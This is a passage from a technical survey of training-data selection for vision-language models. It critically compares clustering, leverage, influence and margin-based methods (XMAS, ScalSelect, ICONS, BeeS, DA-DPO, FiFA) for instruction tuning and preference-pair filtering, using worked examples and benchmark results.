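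On Vision-Flan, a sixth of the pool gave 101.0% over five benchmarks, compared with 94.2% for a random sixth. The method's lead may be less reliable than these results suggest. When Naharas and colleagues reran COINCIDE on a fifth of LLaVA-665K, it beat random selection by only 0.3 points. With a tenth of the pool, they got 94.1% using the original five layers and 91.6% after moving each layer up by one. Such a large drop from a small change could mean that the method is fragile, or that single training runs vary a lot.

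### XMAS: clusters of attention trajectories

Naharas and colleagues object that similar content is the wrong thing to look for, because two examples about different subjects can still have similar gradients. Comparing gradients directly would take billions of numbers per example throughout training. Their method, XMAS, instead tracks how the text in each example attends to the image:

1. Train a small proxy model, again TinyLLaVA-2B, on the whole pool for one pass and save seven checkpoints.
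2. At each checkpoint, run every example through the proxy and record the attention weights from text tokens to image tokens. Add these up over all layers, which gives one matrix per example with a row for each text token and a column for each image token.
3. Add up the five largest singular values of this matrix. (Singular values measure how much of a matrix lies along each of its main directions.) The seven sums, one per checkpoint, are the example's trajectory.
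4. Sort the trajectories into 1,000 clusters with k-means.
5. Divide the budget equally among the clusters, starting with the smallest. If a cluster is smaller than its share, take all of it and spread the unused places over the remaining clusters. Otherwise, take the examples with the most stable trajectories.

Instability is the sum of the absolute changes between neighbouring checkpoints. A trajectory that rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.6 has an instability of 0.6, while one that alternates between 2.0 and 2.4 can have an instability of 2.4. XMAS would select the first before the second.

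A theorem in the paper links attention to gradients. For examples $i$ and $j$, it bounds the distance between their gradients in the target model:

$$\lVert \nabla\mathcal{L}_i - \nabla\mathcal{L}_j\rVert \;\le\; \frac{4}{\sqrt{3}}\,(K_{ij} + 2T) + \frac{8\sqrt{N}}{3\sqrt{3}\,c}$$

Here $K_{ij}$ is the distance between the two examples' text-to-image attention matrices in the proxy, $T$ is the most that proxy and target can differ on any one example, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $c$ is an upper limit on the size of the weights. A second theorem extends the bound to the steps between two checkpoints if the loss surface is nearly flat there.

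The theorem applies to a transformer with one layer and one attention head, trained with squared error instead of the usual next-token loss. It also requires the normalization layer's gain (the factor by which the layer scales its output) to be very small, below about 0.006 for 700 tokens, a hidden size of 4,096 and $c = 1$. With these values, the last term is about 41 even if two examples have identical attention matrices and the proxy is perfect. This makes sense, because two examples can share an attention pattern but have different answers, which pull the weights in different directions. A larger $c$ shrinks the last term but requires an even smaller gain.

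The theorem is also about the distance between whole matrices, whereas XMAS clusters sums of singular values, and very different matrices can have the same sum. Suppose two examples each have one text token and two image patches, and the token's attention to the patches is (0.8, 0.1) in one example and (0.1, 0.8) in the other. Both matrices have a singular value of about 0.81, but the token attends mostly to a different patch in each, and the distance between the matrices is 0.99. Similar trajectories therefore don't guarantee similar attention, let alone similar gradients, so the support for XMAS has to come from its experiments.

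XMAS matched full training with half of LLaVA-665K and 15% of Vision-Flan, but random subsets of those sizes also reached 99.2% and 98.4% on the same ten benchmarks. Its lead over random selection was larger with the smallest subsets, at 1.9 points for 10% of LLaVA-665K and 3.4 points for 5% of Vision-Flan.

The researchers also changed one part of the method at a time, using a tenth of LLaVA-665K.

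| Version | Average relative performance |
|---|---|
| XMAS as described | 95.4% |
| 2,000 clusters | 95.1% |
| Random draws inside clusters | 94.1% |
| 11 checkpoints | 94.1% |
| All attention, including text to text | 94.0% |
| Random subset, without XMAS | 93.5% |
| 800 clusters | 93.3% |
| Five singular values kept separate | 93.0% |
| Attention from the first layer only | 92.9% |

Drawing randomly from balanced clusters beats a plain random subset by only 0.6 points. Preferring examples with stable trajectories adds another 1.3 points, so about two thirds of the total gain comes from scoring individual examples rather than from coverage. Picking the most stable examples from the whole pool would show whether the clusters are needed, but Naharas and colleagues don't report such a run.

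Several versions do worse than random selection, and the result jumps by 2.1 points between 800 and 1,000 clusters. Keeping the five singular values separate lowers the score by 2.4 points, even though it preserves more information about the attention matrix. That extra information should help if the theorem explains why XMAS works.

Drawing equally from each cluster did slightly better than random selection in XMAS but clearly worse than random selection in COINCIDE, possibly because the two methods form different kinds of clusters. COINCIDE groups examples by content, so equal draws select as many examples of rare subjects as of common ones. The largest XMAS cluster contains many of COINCIDE's subjects, so drawing equally from XMAS clusters doesn't shift the mix of subjects in the same way.

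### ScalSelect: spanning the main directions

*ScalSelect* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) selects examples without clusters or a proxy. It runs each example through the first layer of the target's language model and keeps the image tokens that the instruction attends to most, just enough to account for 90% of the attention. It represents the example by the average of those tokens' vectors, so the same photograph gets a different vector when the question concerns a different part of it. Before selection, the researchers remove text-only examples, which have no image tokens, from LLaVA-665K, leaving 625,000 examples.

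The vectors become the rows of a large matrix. After subtracting the mean of each column, the method finds the $k$ directions that account for 90% of the variation. On this pool, nine directions are enough. Each example then gets a leverage score:

$$\pi_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} u_{ij}^2$$

where $u_{ij}^2$ is the share of the variation along direction $j$ that comes from example $i$. Suppose there is only one direction and three examples lie at 3, 1 and −4 along it. The squares add up to 26, so the scores are 0.35, 0.04 and 0.62. ScalSelect keeps the examples with the highest scores.

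This method ranks examples, but unlike in VisNec or CLIP-Score, each example's score depends on the rest of the pool. If 100 examples have identical vectors, their scores can't add up to more than 1, so none of them can score above 0.01. This penalizes repetition but doesn't guarantee a varied subset, because a budget of 100,000 examples over nine directions still leaves room for many similar ones at the same extreme. The method also favours unusual examples, including any that are unusual because they are faulty.

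With 100,000 examples, or 16% of the pool, ScalSelect reached 97.9% of full-data performance, compared with 96.9% for COINCIDE and 95.7% for a random subset. Its lead over COINCIDE depends on the cognition part of MME, where the model trained on its subset scored 308.6 and the model trained on the full pool scored 278.6. Without that test, COINCIDE averages 96.7% and ScalSelect 96.2%, though ScalSelect is still almost two points ahead of random selection. With 400,000 examples, ScalSelect reached 101.2% of full-data performance.

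Changing either of two design choices makes the selected subset worse than a random one. If the column means are not subtracted, the nine directions collapse into one, and performance averages 93.9% relative to full-data training. Using the 16th layer instead of the first gives an average of 93.6%.

Wu, Mao and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL, a much newer model. Training on the 100,000 examples gave the 4-billion-parameter version 104.0% of its full-data performance and the 8-billion-parameter version 102.4%. They suggest that stronger models are more sensitive to redundant data. But these models had already been instruction-tuned, and training on all of an older dataset may have made them worse. The researchers don't report Qwen3-VL's score from before this training or after training on a random subset, so we can't tell whether it did.

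### LESS and ICONS: influence on target tasks

Influence methods start with a small set of validation examples from the task of interest. Suppose the model takes one training step of size $\eta$ on example $z$. Its loss on a validation example $z'$ then changes by approximately

$$\ell(z';\theta_{t+1}) - \ell(z';\theta_t) \approx -\eta\,\big\langle \nabla\ell(z';\theta_t),\, \nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\big\rangle$$

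where $\theta_t$ is the set of weights before the step. If the validation gradient is (1, 0) and $\eta$ is 0.1, a training example with gradient (0.8, 0.6) lowers the validation loss by about 0.08. One with gradient (−0.6, 0.8) raises it by about 0.06. The selector looks for training examples whose gradients line up with those of the validation set.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted this idea to instruction tuning for text-only models. They replaced the training gradient with the update that Adam, the usual optimizer, would make. They also used cosine similarity instead of the plain product, because short answers tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise fill the subset. The influence of $z$ on $z'$ is then

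$$\text{Inf}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\eta_i\, \cos\big(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

where $\Gamma$ is the Adam update, $\theta_i$ the weights after pass $i$ of a short warm-up, and $\bar\eta_i$ the average step size in that pass. The warm-up makes four passes over a random 5% of the pool. To save memory, LESS trains only a small set of added weights and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. An example's final score is its highest influence on any of the target's subtasks. Xia and colleagues report that the top 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples often trains a better model than the whole pool.

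The gradient features can be used with different rules for combining tasks. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) uses them as one of three ways to represent text examples, and compares all three with the target by cosine similarity. ICONS, by Wu and colleagues, applies similar features to vision-language data, using one checkpoint instead of four, and changes the rule for combining tasks.

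The problem with adding up influence scores is that their scale differs from task to task. On LLaVA-665K, the scores for MME are more than six times as spread out as those for VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, so MME would dominate the sum. Taking the highest score, as LESS does, has the same weakness. ICONS gives each task a vote instead:

$$I_{\text{vote}}(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big[\bar{I}_k(z) \ge \tau_k\big]$$

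Here $\bar{I}_k(z)$ is the average influence of $z$ on the validation examples of task $k$, and $\tau_k$ is the cutoff for the top 20% of the pool when the budget is 20%. The bracketed term is 1 if the example makes the cutoff and 0 otherwise. ICONS keeps the examples with the most votes.

With a fifth of LLaVA-665K, voting gave the 98.6% reported earlier, while adding the scores gave 96.4% and taking the highest gave 96.1%. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 1.2 points for ICONS and 2.7 for random selection, so ICONS's 1.2-point lead over COINCIDE is no larger than the variation between runs. On Vision-Flan, a fifth chosen by ICONS gave 99.8% and a random fifth gave 91.6%. On Cambrian-7M, the figures were 98.8% and 95.4%.

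Voting favours examples that help many tasks a little over examples that help one task a lot. The shared subset therefore includes few of the best examples for a task that benefits from different data than most. The best fifth for the English MMBench and the best fifth for GQA overlap by only 3.3%, less than two unrelated fifths would. Training on a subset chosen for the English MMBench alone gave a score of 66.0 on that benchmark, almost the same as the 66.1 from the full pool, while the shared subset gave 63.1.

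After a 45-minute warm-up on eight L40s, computing the gradients took about an hour on 100 A6000 processors. New target tasks can reuse the stored training gradients but need their own validation gradients.

### Keeping the validation set apart from the tests

A selector can use a validation set to identify which parts of a pool matter for a purpose. Clustering can't do this, because it covers large groups of examples even when they are irrelevant. A validation set isn't enough by itself, though. Wu and colleagues also tried a version of ICONS that used the same validation sets and voting but compared the model's final-layer features instead of gradients. It reached 95.2%, slightly less than random selection. Its top choices included copies of the same image and question with the answer options shuffled, probably because LLaVA-665K contains repeated A-OKVQA questions.

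The validation examples must not appear in the final test. A validation gradient depends on the correct answer as well as the question, so the selector favours training examples that make that answer more likely. If the same question is in the test, its answer has influenced which examples the model trained on, even though the model never trained on the question itself. The score then overstates how well the model will do on new questions. Splitting by question may not be enough when a benchmark has several questions about one image, because the selector can still favour training examples that suit the test images. Keeping all questions about an image on the same side of the split is safer.

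Xia and colleagues use separate examples for selection and testing. For MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, they select with 285 examples and test on 18,721. For most of their benchmarks, Wu and colleagues list a validation set much smaller than the test set, such as 398 and 12,578 questions for GQA. For LLaVA-Bench, they list 84 validation and 84 test items but don't state whether these are different. Any overlap there can't explain the main result, because ICONS scored below the full pool on LLaVA-Bench and its average over the other nine benchmarks is 98.7%.

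Even when the validation and test questions don't overlap, the selector has an advantage over COINCIDE and random selection, which don't use the validation questions. Questions from the same benchmark share a format, and Wu and colleagues observe that the top examples for each task are structured like its questions. If a benchmark has only yes-or-no questions, part of the gain may come from practice with that format.

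Tests that played no part in selection are therefore more informative. On eight such tests, the ICONS subset averaged 101.6% of full-data performance, while a random fifth of the pool averaged 91.8%. The ICONS subset beat the full pool on four of the eight and fell short on the other four. Its margin over random selection is harder to interpret because every other selector in the comparison also beat random selection on these tests, including several that had done worse than random on the original ten.

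Selectors without a validation set can also be fitted to the tests. XMAS has settings for the number of clusters, the number of checkpoints and the layers to use, and the researchers compare these settings by average relative performance, the same measure as in the main results. If they chose the defaults from those comparisons, part of the lead over random selection comes from tuning on the tests. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the evaluation data into three parts, one to guide selection, one to choose the selector's settings and one for the final scores.

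## Filtering preference pairs by margin, difficulty and quality

An instruction example is useful if its answer is right and the model can still learn from it. But DPO trains on the difference between two answers, so a pair of excellent answers can be useless. The usefulness of a pair depends on four properties: the margin (how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one), the chance that the label is wrong, the difficulty (how hard it is for the model to tell the answers apart), and the quality of the chosen answer itself.

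These properties don't always go together. Here are four invented pairs for the photograph of a clock tower at 11:20.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Label | Chosen answer is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The clock reads 11:20" | "The clock reads 4:00" | small | right | good |
| "The clock reads 11:20" | "People are swimming in a lake" | large | right | good |
| "The clock reads 4:00" | "The clock reads 11:20" | small | wrong | poor |
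| "The clock reads 4:00" | "People are swimming in a lake" | large | right | poor |

A filter that drops pairs with small margins removes the pair with the swapped times, but it also removes the correctly labelled pair about the time, which is the most likely to teach the model to read a clock. A filter that checks only for a large margin and a correct label keeps the pair that trains the model to say 4:00.

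### What easy and mislabelled pairs do in DPO

Let $m$ be the bracket in the DPO loss, which is $\beta$ times the amount by which training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers. A training step on one pair moves the weights in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

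The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the pair's contribution to the update. It is 0.5 when $m = 0$, about 0.05 when $m = 3$ and about 0.88 when $m = -2$.

Before the first update, $m$ is zero for every pair, however easy, because DPO measures change from the starting model. Even if that model already rates the clock description as a million times likelier than the lake description, training keeps increasing $m$ until it is large. With $\beta = 0.1$, reaching $m = 3$ means multiplying the ratio between the two probabilities by $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so over 100 tokens this takes a factor of only 1.35 per token. Still, the model is moving away from its starting point to learn a distinction it could already make.

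As the model learns from correctly labelled pairs, it also comes to prefer the better answer in mislabelled pairs. For those pairs, $m$ becomes negative and the weight rises above 0.5, so the more the model has learned, the more strongly they train it in the wrong direction. If 5% of a pool is mislabelled and has reached $m = -2$, while the rest has reached $m = 3$, the mislabelled pairs carry nearly half of the total weight.

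A pair can have a high weight late in training because its label is wrong or because the model has failed to learn a correct label, so the loss alone can't distinguish mislabelled pairs from hard ones. This problem causes much of the disagreement between the filters below.

### Removing poor chosen answers

Most of these ideas come from work on text-only models. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that a poor chosen answer does more damage than a good rejected one. When DPO makes a poor answer more likely, it must make other answers less likely, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one. Suppressing one good answer does less harm because the model can still give many others.

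The method trains a reward model, which scores answers, on the same preference data. At the start of each pass over the data, the model being aligned generates a new answer to every prompt. If the reward model scores the new answer above the chosen one, the method discards the pair for the rest of training. As the model improves, chosen answers need higher scores for their pairs to be kept. The quality of the rejected answer doesn't affect whether a pair is discarded.

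One test used a pool in which half the pairs had a chosen answer picked from 16 attempts and the other half had one picked from two. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with the filter on this mixed pool did about as well as one trained without it on high-quality pairs alone. In another test, a quarter of the answers came from the Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness datasets and the starting model wrote the rest. GPT-4o preferred the filtered model's answers to the starting model's 62.8% of the time on helpfulness, compared with 54.3% for ordinary DPO. On harmlessness, the figures were 94.4% and 89.1%.

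These are clear gains, but the main comparisons don't include a run that discards the same number of pairs at random. In the first test, the filtered run could also make twice as many passes over the data.

*LIONs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did include random subsets, and its results were less favourable to filtering. The study used several filters to choose 10,000 pairs for DPO from a pool of 264,000 text pairs. The filters were based on response length, response quality, prompt diversity or a mixture of these. The researchers also designed a filter that removes pairs whose scores differ by less than 2, groups the rest by the size of the difference, and picks the pairs with the highest-scoring chosen answers from each group.

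Only their own filter did as well as a random 10,000 pairs on both benchmarks, and a random 100,000 beat every filter. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which a model judge compares answers to difficult questions, the two-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 8.8% before DPO, 12.7% after training on a random 10,000 pairs and 14.9% after 100,000. The smaller set gave about 64% of the larger set's gain. With 500 questions, chance could account for part of a two-point difference, but the larger set also did better on the other benchmark, an average over reasoning, mathematics and knowledge tests. More passes over the smaller set don't seem to make up for having fewer pairs, because performance quickly levelled off when Yu, Wu and colleagues trained for longer on a fixed number of pairs.

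### Keeping pairs with a large margin

The argument for choosing pairs with large margins is that preference labels are noisy. In the usual model of preferences, the chance that the better answer is preferred is $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the difference between the two answers' rewards. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) adds to this difference an error that could come from a careless annotator or an inaccurate reward model.

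Suppose the true difference is 2, so the better answer should win 88% of the time. If the error is equally likely to be +2 or −2, the better answer wins 98% of the time when the error is +2 and 50% when it is −2, or 74% on average. Fitting a model to these labels gives an estimated difference of only 1.05. Deng and colleagues call this "parameter shrinkage", because noisy labels pull the fitted weights towards zero. With a true difference of 6, the same error lowers the better answer's win rate only from 99.8% to 99.1%, so labels on such pairs are much more reliable.

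Selecting by an estimated margin also favours pairs whose error happened to be positive, which inflates the fitted weights. Deng and colleagues expect this inflation to offset some of the shrinkage, but acknowledge that it can go too far, in which case training needs regularization or early stopping.

Their selector, BeeS, combines margins from different sources:

1. Train a small model with DPO on a random sample of the pool. The main experiments used a three-billion-parameter model and 2,000 pairs.
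2. For each pair in the pool, compute an external margin, which is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model gives to the two answers. Also compute an implicit margin, which measures how far the small DPO run shifted probability from the rejected answer to the chosen one.
3. Clip each margin to a fixed range, rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, and treat the result as the probability that the label is right.
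4. Combine the probabilities and keep the pairs with the highest values.

For two sources with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the combined value is

$$P = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

If the sources give 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 0.97. If they give 0.9 and 0.1, the two values cancel out and the result is 0.5. The formula assumes that the sources make independent errors, which is plausible for these two because Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the external and implicit margins.

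The table shows a three-billion-parameter model's win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Each subset contains 2,000 pairs. TL;DR is a summarization dataset, HH is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and UltraFeedback contains model answers to varied prompts, with a quality score for each answer.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |
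| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| External margin near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Largest external margin | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Largest implicit margin | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |

Neither margin is reliable alone. The implicit margin does worse than random selection on TL;DR, and the external margin does slightly worse than random on HH. BeeS does well on all three, although it doesn't beat the full pool on HH. The full pool is a weak baseline on TL;DR, where even a random subset beats it by almost ten points.

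The comparison is more demanding with a larger model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct. Before DPO on UltraFeedback, it scored 22.9% on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0, measured by length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Training on the full pool raised the score to 28.6%. Training on a random 6,000 pairs, a tenth of the pool, didn't improve it (22.7%), but training on the same number of pairs selected with BeeS raised it to 30.0%.

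In another experiment on the same model, training on 3,000 selected pairs roughly matched training on the full set, which was 20 times larger. The pairs came from a version of UltraFeedback with answers written by the model itself. For the selected subset, Deng and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01. This might help because $m$ grows more slowly with a smaller $\beta$, so pairs keep contributing to the gradient after the model has started to separate them. Because $\beta$ was changed, the result depends on the training settings as well as the selector.

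*LIONs* and BeeS conflict less than they seem to. In both, a random subset did worse than a much larger set on general chat tests. Most of the filters in *LIONs* scored pairs on something other than the margin, and the one that did about as well as random selection first discards pairs with small score differences. The *LIONs* pool also mixes six datasets, so a small subset could lose much of the data for some tasks.

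### Pairs that help one model and harm another

A reward model gives a pair the same margin whichever model will train on it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, challenge this approach with an influence method similar to LESS and ICONS. For a pair $d$, they use

$$\text{Inf}(d) = \beta\,\sigma(-m_d)\,\big\langle G_{\text{val}},\; \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\rangle$$

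where $G_{\text{val}}$ is the average update direction over a set of validation pairs. A positive value means that training on $d$ should lower the validation loss. Both $m_d$ and the gradients depend on the current weights, so the same pair can have a positive value for one model and a negative value for another. Zhang and colleagues report that this happens in practice, with some pairs helping one model and harming another.

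They also found that the pairs with the highest influence values are not the best to train on. They trained two small language models on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, computed each pair's influence using 3,000 validation pairs, and split the training pairs into equal thirds by influence. They then continued training on each third separately and measured the loss on 300 test pairs.

With the lowest third, the test loss rose and the models began to prefer the rejected answers. With the highest third, the loss fell at first and then rose, even though the average margin kept growing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the margins of a few pairs become very large while those of many others shrink. The loss fell steadily only with the middle third. They argue that annotators' preferences are subjective, which makes a validation set an imperfect guide, so pairs that fit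 it extremely well are suspect too. ICONS, by contrast, favours examples with high influence.

Computing influence exactly for these 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on one H100 for a one-billion-parameter model, so the researchers replaced it with two scores that need no gradients. One is the pair's current loss minus its loss under a second model trained on the validation set, and the other is $m$. Computing both scores took five minutes, and the pairs they selected overlapped by about 70% to 78% with those selected by exact influence. Across several models and tests, the combined score raised the average win rate by 13.58% over full-data training while using 50% to 64% of the pairs.

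If the value of a preference pair depends on the model, a published subset may not suit a new model. Selection with SAE-V also depends on a particular model, because it filters by that model's internal features. But some of the value carries over between models. BeeS subsets with 10% of the data also beat the full pool on Mistral and Qwen models, by 8.0 points on Mistral-7B, 6.5 on Qwen-2.5-7B and only 0.2 on Qwen-2.5-14B.

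### Weighting image pairs by difficulty

For vision-language models, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (*DA-DPO*, 2026) take almost the opposite approach to BeeS. They regard large-margin pairs as easy and try to limit how far those pairs move the model. Their method, Difficulty-Aware DPO (DA-DPO), keeps the whole pool and changes how each pair affects training.

Their main pool, BPO, contains 180,000 pairs in which the rejected answer is deliberately flawed. Some of these answers come from prompting a model in a way that makes it use the image less, and others from a language model that inserts errors. A small margin in this pool can therefore mean that the error is subtle but the label is correct, whereas in a pool of ordinary model answers it often means that neither answer is clearly better. This may explain why the two methods treat large margins so differently.

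DA-DPO estimates the difficulty of a preference pair in two ways. The first uses CLIP to measure each answer's similarity to the image, then subtracts the rejected answer's similarity from the chosen answer's. The second does the same subtraction with the log-probability that LLaVA-1.5-7B assigns to each answer given the image and question. In both cases, a larger difference means an easier pair.

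The two differences have different scales, so the method subtracts the average over the pool, divides by the standard deviation and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1 with the cumulative normal distribution. An average difference becomes 0.5, and one standard deviation above average becomes 0.84. With $\hat c$ for the CLIP value and $\hat g$ for the LLaVA value, the pair's factor is

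$$\hat\beta = 1 + \frac{a_c\,\hat c + a_g\,\hat g}{a_c + a_g}$$

Here $a_c$ and $a_g$ are the shares of pairs on which CLIP and LLaVA score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. On BPO, this gives weights of 53% for CLIP and 47% for LLaVA. If the clock pair with 11:20 and 4:00 is one standard deviation below the average for CLIP and at the average for LLaVA, its factor is about 1.32. If the pair with the lake is two standard deviations above the average for CLIP and one above for LLaVA, its factor is about 1.91.

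The training loss on the pair becomes $-\log\sigma(\hat\beta m)$, which is equivalent to raising $\beta$ for that pair. Qiu and colleagues describe this as down-weighting easy pairs, but that is true only later in training. The strength of the push is now $\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta m)$:

| Current $m$ | Hardest pair ($\hat\beta = 1$) | Easiest pair ($\hat\beta = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
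| 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.005 |

At the start of training, the easiest pair's gradient is twice as large as the hardest pair's. It becomes the smaller of the two once $m$ passes 0.88, and by $m = 3$ it is about a tenth the size of the hardest pair's. Under DA-DPO, the model therefore learns easy pairs quickly, and they then contribute little to training. This fits the reward curves on held-out pairs, where the gap between the easiest and hardest quarters stayed smaller than in ordinary DPO.

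Answer length can distort both difficulty estimates. CLIP accepts only a limited length of text, so the researchers cut off long answers, and an error near the end of one may not affect the score. The LLaVA estimate adds up log-probabilities over tokens, so a pair can look hard just because its chosen answer is longer. If each token has a probability of about 50%, ten extra tokens lower the total by about 7.

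A more serious problem is that a low score can mean either a hard pair or a wrong label. On BPO, LLaVA gives the chosen answer the higher score in only 64% of pairs, so in the hardest quarter by this measure, it never scores the chosen answer higher. DA-DPO treats these pairs as hard and keeps training on them longest. That is reasonable when the rejected answers contain deliberate errors, but riskier in a pool such as Align-Anything, where people often disagree about the labels.

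### Whether weighting beats deletion

Qiu and colleagues compare DA-DPO with ordinary DPO trained on BPO after removing the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of the data, as ranked by the same difficulty score. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Object HalBench measures hallucination, and SeedBench, like GQA, tests general visual understanding.

| Run | Object HalBench (lower is better) | GQA | SeedBench |
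|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.7 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 43.3 | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.3$ | 45.3 | 56.8 | 54.7 |
| DPO without the easiest 10% | 39.0 | 53.4 | 50.3 |
| DPO without the easiest 25% | 38.3 | 53.3 | 51.1 |
| DPO without the easiest 50% | 42.7 | 56.3 | 52.2 |
| DA-DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 39.7 | 59.8 | 64.8 |

Deletion reduces hallucination at least as well as weighting does, provided it removes only 10% or 25% of the pairs. (The paper's comparison with deletion gives DA-DPO a score of 37.7 on Object HalBench, which would put it slightly ahead, but two other tables give 39.7.) DA-DPO has a clearer advantage in general ability. Every DPO run lowers the GQA and SeedBench scores, and DA-DPO lowers them least. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deleting the easy pairs also removes useful variety. They don't report a run that deletes the same number of pairs at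 random, so it is unclear how much the deletion results depend on the difficulty score.

The choice of $\beta$ also affects the comparison with ordinary DPO. The headline result uses $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO and 0.2 for DA-DPO. Because $\hat\beta$ averages about 1.5, DA-DPO's effective $\beta$ averages about 0.3, so DPO at 0.3 is the fairer baseline.

On AMBER, another hallucination test, the hallucination rate is 35.7% for DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ and 28.0% for DA-DPO. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 in DPO lowers the rate to 29.4%, so most of the improvement needs no difficulty scores. The evidence for DA-DPO is stronger on the other benchmarks. The researchers tried four values of $\beta$ for each method, and the worst DA-DPO run beat the best DPO run on both SeedBench and Object HalBench.

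They also trained ordinary DPO on each quarter of the pool separately, ordered by difficulty. With CLIP as the measure, the hardest quarter gave 41.3 on Object HalBench, slightly better than the full pool's 43.3, while the easiest gave 52.7, barely better than the untrained model. With LLaVA as the measure, the hardest and easiest quarters were nearly tied, at 46.7 and 46.3, and the next-to-hardest quarter did best at 42.3. The researchers suspect that the hardest quarter contains mislabelled pairs, such as ones whose rejected answer is correct. As in the influence experiments, the best pairs were neither the easiest nor the hardest, but only when LLaVA was the measure.

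DA-DPO also helped on two smaller pools. On 10,000 human-labelled pairs from LLaVA-RLHF, ordinary DPO raised the Object HalBench hallucination rate from 54.7 to 58.3, while DA-DPO lowered it to 48.0. On 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, which GPT-4V labelled, the results were close, with DPO at 49.0 and DA-DPO at 48.3.

Scoring BPO takes about 41 hours on one A100, nearly all of it for LLaVA. Qiu and colleagues estimate that training and running a reward model would take 282 hours. But DA-DPO keeps every pair, so the scoring adds to the compute needed for training instead of reducing it.

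### Choosing text pairs for a visual reward model

Preference pairs with images are scarcer than text-only ones, so selection can also help by finding text-only pairs to add to the training data. RoVRM (2024), a reward model for answers about images, is also trained on text-only pairs. Its developers choose these pairs with optimal transport, a way to measure how far apart two collections are.

Think of each pair as a point in a space where similar pairs lie close together. Let $C_{ij}$ be the distance between text pair $i$ and image pair $j$. If there are $n$ text pairs and $k$ image pairs, the transport distance is

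$$\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,C_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j T_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac{1}{k}$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the share of the total that moves from $i$ to $j$. The constraints mean that every image pair must receive its share.

Suppose three quarters of the image pairs are about describing scenes and one quarter is about counting. A text subset containing only descriptions has to match a quarter of its weight to the distant counting pairs, which increases the total distance between the two sets. A subset with the same mix as the image data has a smaller total distance. Choosing the nearest text pairs one at a time wouldn't ensure that mix, because they could all be descriptions. Similarity to the image data doesn't show whether a label is right, however, so label noise still needs a separate check.

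### FiFA and image generators

The same problems arise for models that produce images, where the prompt is text and the chosen and rejected outputs are pictures. The probability of a whole picture is too hard to compute, so DPO for these models compares how accurately the current and starting models remove noise from each picture.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced a selector called FiFA. It looks for a subset $S$ that maximizes

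$$f(S) = \sum_{(c,x_w,x_l)\in S}\Big[\,\big|r(c,x_w) - r(c,x_l)\big| + \alpha\,q(c)\Big] + \gamma\,H(C)$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x_w$ and $x_l$ are the chosen and rejected images, and $r$ is a reward model's score. The first term is the margin. The second, $q(c)$, is a language model's rating of the prompt from 0 to 10, with low ratings for typos and trivial requests and a zero for sexual or violent content. $H(C)$ is the entropy of the prompts in the subset, which is higher when they are more spread out. The researchers set both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5.

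Finding the subset with the best entropy isn't practical for a large pool. FiFA therefore replaces the entropy with a score for each prompt, the logarithm of its distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the whole pool. Each pair then has a score of its own:

$$\tilde f = \big|r(c,x_w) - r(c,x_l)\big| + \alpha\,q(c) + \gamma\log\lVert c - c^{k\text{-NN}}\rVert$$

A pair with a margin of 3.0, a prompt rating of 4 and a distance of 0.5 scores 3.0 + 2.0 − 0.35 = 4.65. Another pair with a prompt rating of 9 and a distance of 1.2 scores 6.09, so FiFA ranks it higher even though its margin is only 1.5. The selector keeps the highest-scoring pairs, up to five per prompt, and doubles that limit if there are too few pairs.

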